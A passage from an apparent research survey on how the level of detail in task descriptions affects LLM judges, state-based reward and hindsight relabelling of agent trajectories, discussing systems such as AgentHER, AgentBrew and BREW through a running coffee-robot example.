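The table is better evidence about which questions are hard than about which level is hard. Feasibility is the hardest question. People considered the targeted subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol considered it infeasible in only 5.1%. As Wang and colleagues point out, it isn't always clear whether something is impossible or the agent just hasn't found the right menu yet. People also agreed less about feasibility and progress than about targets and completion.

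The level also affects which agents look best. Claude Opus 4.8 completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks, the highest share of any agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 74.8%. But Sol completed more of the feasible subgoals overall, 93.1% compared with 86.7% for Opus 4.8.

Sol was both the judge and one of the agents being judged. Wang and colleagues are less worried about Sol favouring itself because it placed four other agents above itself, but it did so only when they count whole tasks. When they count subgoals, the three GPT-5.6 models take the top three places. The task ranking is therefore weak reassurance, although the subgoal ranking doesn't show that the judge was biased, since the three models may well deserve their places.

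Judging individual steps can reveal problems that a verdict on the result would miss. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A judge who checked only the result would rate this run as highly as one without those steps.

### Comparing states of the world

A judge can also compare the final state with a goal state, without describing the agent's actions. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* does this with a method called StateFactory, which compares the two states attribute by attribute and combines the results. For the coffee errand, the goal state might be a mug that contains coffee and stands on the user's desk. Daniel's mug has both attributes, so the robot gets a full score. If the goal state also required that the mug belong to the user or the office, the robot would match only two of the three attributes.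 The level of description now depends on which attributes the goal state includes, so someone still has to think of including ownership.

Even a precise measurement needs interpreting. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to move an image to the right side of a slide. The judge found that the image's left edge had moved from position 364 to 930, past the slide's centre at about 834. The judge reasonably passed the attempt, but a user who wanted the image against the right margin would have disagreed.

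Final states also don't show how the agent reached them. If the robot had taken Daniel's mug, then washed and returned it after the user finished her coffee, the office would look as though nothing had happened, even if Daniel had spent the morning looking for his mug.

### Why separately written descriptions drift apart

With a checklist or a fixed list of subgoals, a judge checks every attempt at a task against the same items. When a judge writes a new description for each attempt, the level of description can vary. Suppose two robots run the same errand in the same way, except that one uses a blue mug and the other a white one. A model that describes the runs separately might write "make coffee" for one and "fill the white mug at the machine and carry it to the desk" for the other. The robots then seem to have had quite different goals, even though most of the difference came from how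 the model described the runs.

Drift is likely because a single recording doesn't show which details will matter later. The colour of the mug distinguishes one run from the other, but a model given only one run has no evidence of that. Even a length limit or how prominently the mug appears on camera can then make the description more general or more specific. The fact counts from Cohen and colleagues show that the choice of method alone can have a large effect.

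For this reason, a 2026 paper on skill transfer has a model describe two trajectories in one pass. The model can then use the same words for whatever the runs have in common, and mention the mug in both descriptions or in neither. But a model that sees two runs side by side might look for contrasts and exaggerate a trivial one. Two long recordings in one prompt may also overload the model, as several checklist items did.

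The problem is worse for infer-and-compare, because the instruction and the inferred goal always come from different writers. Producing both in one pass would mean showing the model the instruction. However, a trainer could have the model describe several attempts at the same instruction together, without showing it the instruction. The descriptions would then be at roughly the same level, and differences in reward would mostly reflect what the robots did. But that level might not suit the instruction, since all the descriptions could leave out the mug.

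### Varying only the level

A direct test of the effect of level would change only the description and keep the attempts, the judge, the evidence and the measure of accuracy fixed. None of the comparisons above does this. The tools also change in AJ-Bench's office tasks, the measure of accuracy changes in OSWorld-Pro, and the two columns from MyPCBench differ only in how the verdicts are combined.

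Peng and colleagues came closer with an experiment on a fifth of their items. They varied the judge's prompt and kept the outputs, items and human labels the same. A strict version required explicit and complete satisfaction, and a flexible version accepted equivalent wording. On coding items, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These effects are large, but the items stayed at the same level of description, so the experiment measured the effect of strictness.

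The direct test is hard to design because the correct verdict can change with the level. The office robot made coffee, but in a mug it wasn't entitled to use, so a judge would be right to pass it on "make coffee" and fail it on "make coffee in a mug you are entitled to use". The experiment would therefore need a human label for every attempt at every level, and another for whether the attempt deserves a reward overall. Researchers could then measure how accurate judges are at each level and check whether accurate verdicts at that level help predict which attempts deserve a reward. Judges might be most accurate about steps like pressing the button, from which a trainer can learn very little about whether the user and her colleagues would be happy.

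The descriptions should also differ in only one ordering at a time. If an experiment changed both the purpose and the amount of detail, it could find that higher-level descriptions are easier to judge but not show which change was responsible.

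## Rewriting the instruction to fit what the agent did

An inferred goal that doesn't match the instruction can still be useful for training. If a robot told to make coffee in the white mug uses the blue one, it has failed at its task but has demonstrated well how to make coffee in the blue mug. *Hindsight relabelling* replaces the original instruction with the inferred goal, which the robot did achieve, so that it can learn from the attempt as a success. The new instruction's level of description then determines which requests the robot learns to answer with these actions.

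### When the goal is a state

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique for reinforcement learning in which the reward records only success or failure. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, but a person can conclude that the shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

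Andrychowicz and colleagues tested an agent that had to turn a row of bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time, with the same penalty at every step until it succeeded. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts by acting at random will almost never succeed. They therefore stored each attempt twice, once with the real target and once as if the agent's final pattern had been the target. This change let the agent solve rows of up to 50 bits, compared with at most 13 without it.

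In this setting a goal $g$ is a yes-or-no test $f_g$ on states of the world. To relabel an attempt, the designer needs a function $m$ that turns any state $s$ into a goal that the state meets:

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

The choice of $m$ fixes the new goal's level of description in the generality order. If $m$ returns the whole state, the new goal specifies every detail. In the experiments with a robot arm, $m$ returned only the position of the box or puck the arm had to move, so the angles of the arm's joints did not matter. The condition requires only that the new goal be true of the state, so it would even allow a goal that every state meets, the equivalent of "help the user". This caused no trouble because the researchers chose $m$ by hand to produce the kind of goal the robot would later receive.

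*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) compares three ways of choosing the new goal in planning problems, where a state is a list of facts. For example, an agent might have to build a tower with block A on B and B on C, but instead build one with D on E and E on F.

- The most specific version takes the whole final state as the new goal, including the position of every block the agent never touched.
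- Another version keeps whichever of the requested facts came true. In this case none did, so the attempt provides no new goal. If the agent had at least put B on C, that would have become the goal.
- The last version replaces the names in the request with blanks, which gives "one block on a second, and the second on a third". It then looks for blocks in the final state that fit the pattern, and the new goal is "D on E and E on F".

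The two versions that use the original request learned policies that worked on large problems, and Ståhlberg and Geffner found them more effective than the version that uses whole states. One likely reason is that the new goals in these two versions resemble the goals the agent eventually has to reach, which never mention every block.

Filling in the blanks would change the coffee robot's instruction to "make coffee in the blue mug", because the request for a white mug shows that the choice of mug matters and the trajectory shows that the robot took the blue one. But the method needs a request that is already split into separate facts, and it needs a complete list of what is true at the end. An agent that works from ordinary sentences has neither, so someone has to decide how specifically to word its new goal.

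### AgentHER: a true label at the right level of detail

In Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, a language model does the wording. The system relabels failed attempts by agents that use websites and software tools, in four stages:

1. A keyword search or a model classifies the failure. It discards attempts with nothing to recover or with serious errors, such as invented observations.
2. A model lists what the agent achieved, whatever its original goal was, and may include only what the trajectory directly supports.
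3. GPT-4o mini reads this list and the original request, and writes a new request. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the new request against the trajectory. GPT-4o mini gets up to three attempts.
4. A program stores the new request with the old actions as a training example.

Two lines in the prompt for GPT-4o mini do the most to set the level of description: "Every assertion in the prompt must be satisfied by the trajectory" and "Match the complexity and style of the original prompt."

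The line about assertions, taken alone, favours vague requests, because a true request stays true when it is made more general but can become false when a detail is added. If a model gets each assertion right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, all five assertions in a request will be true only 86% of the time. "Make coffee" would be a safer request to write, and "help the user" would be safer still. The size principle would favour the narrower description because it makes the actions less of a coincidence, but the line only requires the request to be true.

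The line about complexity makes "make coffee" too simple if the original request specified a mug and a destination. The model has to add other details that are true of what the agent did, but the line doesn't specify which ones. "Make coffee in the blue mug and bring it to the desk" matches the complexity of the original, but so does "make coffee with the left gripper and pass the printer on the way". Another line requires a request that a real user might plausibly make, which should rule out the second instruction.

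The system also enforces one of the two requirements better than the other. Qwen checks every assertion and has instructions to be conservative, but it receives only the new request and the trajectory, so it can't tell when a request is simpler than the original. Only GPT-4o mini, which writes the request, can apply that standard.

In one of Ding's two worked examples, a user on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, asked for all of their open issues that had gone 30 days without an update, with their labels. The agent opened a page with 11 open issues, filtered them down to the eight with recent updates, and reported that there were no stale ones. The rewritten request is for all the user's open issues, with their labels and the dates of their last updates. It leaves out the 30-day condition, which the agent got wrong. Ding attributes the failure to a lack of stale issues, but from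 these figures there seem to have been three. Both models accepted the attempt, but it is doubtful that it fulfilled even the easier request, because the agent's closing summary mentioned only eight open issues.

In the other example, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with vegan menus that was open after 9 pm on Sundays. The rewritten request is for the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu, including its rating and opening hours. The recorded rationale is that the Michelin star and the late Sunday hours are absent from the new request and "therefore satisfied vacuously", but any failed requirement can be satisfied by deleting it.

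Each new request contains about as many details as the original, so the line about complexity seems to have had some effect. But the new requests replace conditions the agent had to meet with information it had to report. An agent trained mainly on such examples would get plenty of practice at reporting and much less at filtering. These two examples may not be typical of the whole dataset, since Ding found requests for conditional retrieval and price-range comparison among the relabelled attempts but not among the original successes.

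To check the labels, Ding had three annotators judge whether each trajectory was "a correct and complete demonstration" of its new request. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, they accepted 159 of 169 labels (94.1%) when only one model had approved them and 133 of 137 (97.1%) when both had. Some of the improvement could be chance.

This precision measures whether a label is true of the trajectory, but a true label can still be at a useless level of description. The annotators never saw the original request, so they couldn't have noticed if a label left out one of its conditions. A system that labelled every successful coffee errand "make a hot drink" would score 100%. The annotators also judged 38.7% of a sample of labels that the filter had rejected to be valid. It would be useful to know whether the rejected labels were more detailed than the accepted ones. If so, the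 filter makes the training set more general even when the model that writes the labels does not.

The relabelled failures helped in training. Ding compared four models trained on successful attempts alone with the same models trained on successes plus relabelled failures. On 200 WebArena tasks kept out of training, adding the relabelled failures raised success rates by 7.6–8.7 percentage points, for example from 17.8% to 26.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. On ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, the gains were 7.6–11.4 points.

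In further runs with Qwen2.5-7B, removing the confidence filter raised the share of invalid labels from 2.9% to 15.0% and lowered the success rate to 22.3%, so it matters whether the labels are correct. However, attaching random requests to the failures still gave 20.4%, which is better than training on successes alone. Nearly a third of the gain therefore seems not to depend on whether the request fits the actions, let alone on its level of description. None of the runs varied how specific the new requests were.

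Part of the training may soften the effect of vague labels. Besides imitating the relabelled attempts, the model trains on pairs in which the new request is right for the actions and the original request is wrong. If the new request is "make coffee" and the original was "make coffee in the white mug", the robot learns that using the blue mug suits the first request but not the second, so the pair still includes the colour that the new label leaves out. Success fell by 2.5 points without these pairs, which fits this explanation but could have other causes.

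### AgentBrew: weighting actions by what they reveal

Lyu and colleagues wanted to train agents for applications that have no predefined tasks and no way to check success. They collected about 8,500 trajectories by having an agent explore GitHub, the note-taking app Notion and PostgreSQL databases. Their system, AgentBrew, relabels nearly all of them, whether or not the agent succeeded.

After AgentBrew discards the agent's written reasoning, a model infers an instruction from what is left. The instruction has to describe the outcome rather than the steps, which keeps it from being too low in the means-end order. In the coffee errand, the steps would be "take a mug, put it under the machine and press the button", while the outcome is a coffee on the user's desk.

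Even with the reasoning removed, the prompt still includes the original task, which the model must "minimally edit" until it fits the trajectory. The prompt also includes the instruction "Prefer deleting unsupported details over replacing them with new speculative ones." If the user asked for coffee in the white mug at her desk and the robot used the blue mug, the natural edit is "make coffee and bring it to the desk". This resembles the version by Ståhlberg and Geffner that keeps only the requested facts that came true. Each deletion preserves the purpose of the instruction but makes it more general.

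AgentBrew then gives each action a credit for how much it reveals about the inferred instruction, which looks like a safeguard against vague labels. A reference language model $\pi$ estimates the probability of the inferred instruction $\hat I$ before it sees any actions and again after each one. Write $\tau_{\le t}$ for the first $t$ actions with their replies, so that $\tau_{\le 0}$ is empty. The credit of action $t$ is the resulting rise in log-probability:

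$$w_t = \log \pi(\hat I \mid \tau_{\le t}) - \log \pi(\hat I \mid \tau_{\le t-1}).$$

When we add up the credits, each intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t = \log \pi(\hat I \mid \tau) - \log \pi(\hat I) \;\le\; -\log \pi(\hat I).$$

The inequality holds because a probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. The total credit for a trajectory is therefore at most the surprise value of the instruction. Suppose the reference model assigns "help the user" a probability of 1 in 20, "make coffee" 1 in 1,000 and "make coffee in the blue mug" 1 in 50,000. With natural logarithms, the maximum credit is 3.0, 6.9 and 10.8 respectively. Each added word multiplies the instruction's probability by at most 1, so adding detail never lowers the maximum.

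A detail also has to be visible in the trajectory to raise the score. "Make coffee in the green mug" would have a high maximum score too, but a trajectory showing a blue mug would make that instruction less probable. AgentHER's assertion rule lacks something like this measure, which rewards details only when they are both surprising and supported.

In practice, Lyu and colleagues divide the log-probability by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the instruction. If each word is one token, the ceiling for "Make coffee" becomes 3.5, which is higher than the 1.8 for the more detailed instruction, because words like "in the" are easy to predict and lower the longer instruction's average. "Help the user" still has the lowest ceiling, at 1.0, but only because its words are so predictable.

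The next step removes the ceiling's effect on training altogether. AgentBrew sets negative credits to zero and rescales the rest within each trajectory:

$$\tilde w_t = \frac{2\,\max(w_t, 0)}{\max_j \max(w_j, 0)}.$$

The action with the highest credit gets a weight of 2, however small that credit was. Multiplying every credit in a trajectory by the same positive number changes nothing, so it no longer matters whether the instruction could earn 3 or 30. (The division by length cancels out as well.) This table uses invented credits for an errand in which the robot walks to the rack, takes the blue mug, fills it with coffee and carries it to the desk:

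| Inferred instruction | Credits for the four actions | Total credit | Weights in training | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |
| Make coffee | 0, 0.6, 6, 0 | 6.6 | 0, 0.2, 2, 0 | 2.2 |
| Make coffee in the blue mug | 0, 3, 6, 0 | 9 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 3 |

The vaguest instruction has the least credit but gets the most total weight, because its small credits happen to be equal. If they were less even, its total weight would be smaller, but its best action would still count as much as the best action under any other instruction. A trajectory drops out only if none of its actions has positive credit.

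Lyu and colleagues say that poorly fitting instructions give uniformly low credits, which the rescaling reduces to almost nothing. The formula does this for negative credits, but not for small positive ones. They do have evidence that the credits respond to bad labels. When GPT-5 sorted instruction-trajectory pairs into well aligned and misaligned, the misaligned pairs had lower average and total credit. A trainer could use that difference by also weighting each trajectory by its total credit before rescaling.

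The credits still distinguish between actions within one trajectory, and they depend heavily on how specific the instruction is. In the table, taking the blue mug has a weight of 1 when the instruction mentions the mug and 0.2 when it doesn't. A general label therefore changes which request the robot associates with its actions, and the robot also learns less from the actions that the missing detail would have explained.

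An action can also be essential but uninformative. Once the robot has filled the mug with coffee, carrying it to the desk may add little to the probability of the instruction "make coffee for the user", although the user can't drink the coffee until it arrives. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy for the quality of an action and may miss some causal effects.

They used Notion to test the effect of rewriting the instruction. The trained agent completed 7.1% of the test tasks with the original instructions and 14.2% with the inferred ones. Both runs used the credits, so the instructions were the main difference. All the Notion accuracies they report are close to multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test had 28 tasks and that the agent completed four instead of two. The average score with partial credit, which depends less on one or two tasks, rose from 65.6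 to 70.1. The result supports relabelling, but the test compared instructions that often didn't fit the actions with instructions that mostly did. It doesn't show whether less deletion would have worked better.

### The same behaviour as failure and as success

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) uses relabelling to write advice for an agent instead of retraining it. In the BREW system, a model reads past attempts, each marked as a success or a failure, and collects what it learns in notes. The agent looks up relevant notes when it starts a new task.

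When an attempt counts as a failure, BREW's model writes a note that the approach doesn't work, but when the same behaviour counts as a success under a different task, it writes a note recommending the approach for tasks of that kind. Kirtania and colleagues therefore take failed attempts, have a model write a new task that the behaviour would satisfy, and run the agent again on the new task. About half of the former failures then become successes.

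For the coffee robot, the original request for a white mug might produce the note "don't just take the nearest mug". If the new task is "make coffee", the note might be "take the nearest mug, it saves time". Both are good advice as long as each note includes the kind of request it applies to. If the new task is "make coffee in the blue mug", the note becomes "check the colour and take the blue one". The robot moved the same way each time, so the advice differs only because the task is worded differently.

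Relabelling improved results on all three of Kirtania and colleagues' benchmarks. With their main method of building the notes, success on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 56.8% to 61.7% with one pair of models and from 65.8% to 68.3% with another. The gains were 3.4 points on a customer service benchmark and 1.7 points on a spreadsheet benchmark. But relabelling also added runs of the agent and about 40% more calls to language models while building the notes. A comparison that used the same effort for more attempts at the original tasks would show how much of the gain comes from the new wording.

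Running the agent again could also test a label's level of description, though Kirtania and colleagues don't use it that way. A vague label would produce widely varying behaviour. If a robot told to "make coffee" takes a different mug on each run, the instruction leaves the choice of mug open. If "make coffee in the blue mug" reliably reproduces the original errand, it captures more of what happened. The trainer would still have to decide which differences matter, and could waste effort on a label that reproduces irrelevant details, such as the robot's route past the printer.

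### What an agent would learn from labels at the wrong level

AgentHER, AgentBrew and BREW were each tested with one way of wording the labels, so the likely effects of a consistent error in level mostly have to be worked out by reasoning. The reasoning is clearest for an agent that learns by imitation. Suppose a robot has made coffee 100 times, 25 times in each of four mugs, one of them white, and every attempt is labelled "make coffee". After training on these attempts, the robot should use the white mug about a quarter of the time. That is fine for a user who only wants coffee. But the labels never mention the white mug, so unless the robot has learned what "white" means from another source, it would still use that mug only about a quarter of the time when a user asks for it.

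If the labels include the mug's colour, the robot gets 25 examples of each colour and can learn to follow that detail. But it then has no example of the plain request "make coffee", which may be the most common one. Longer labels that also mention the gripper and the route would make each example nearly unique and unlike anything a user would say. Both problems may be milder for an agent built on a language model than for a robot that starts from nothing, because the model has already learned what "white" means and can probably handle shorter requests than those in its training examples.

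A robot trained on labels that are too low in the means-end order, like "press the button", learns to carry out single steps on request, but not which steps to choose when someone asks for coffee. If the labels are too high, like "get the user ready for her call", it learns that coffee is the way to prepare for a call, and might bring one to a user who needed her slides. Labels that are too high would be harmless if the training set included many ways of preparing for calls, but a robot that has only run coffee errands can't provide those examples.

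The comparison by Ståhlberg and Geffner is the most direct evidence, but it concerns only one of these errors. In their planning problems, goals that specified the whole state worked less well than goals modelled on the original request, which supports the argument that labels can be too specific. The result provides little evidence about the means-end order, because their goals are lists of facts, the agent starts with no knowledge of language, and none of the three versions changes the purpose of the goal.

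A trainer may not have to choose a single level. Andrychowicz and colleagues replayed each attempt with several goals, and a language agent could likewise train on one errand labelled separately as "make coffee", "make coffee in the blue mug" and "bring the user a coffee". All three labels are true, and from them the agent would learn what a detailed request adds and what a plain one leaves open. The extra labels would be cheap, since relabelling in AgentHER cost about a seventh of a cent per accepted example. To avoid overtraining on errands with many descriptions, the trainer could give each trajectory the same total weight and divide it among the labels.
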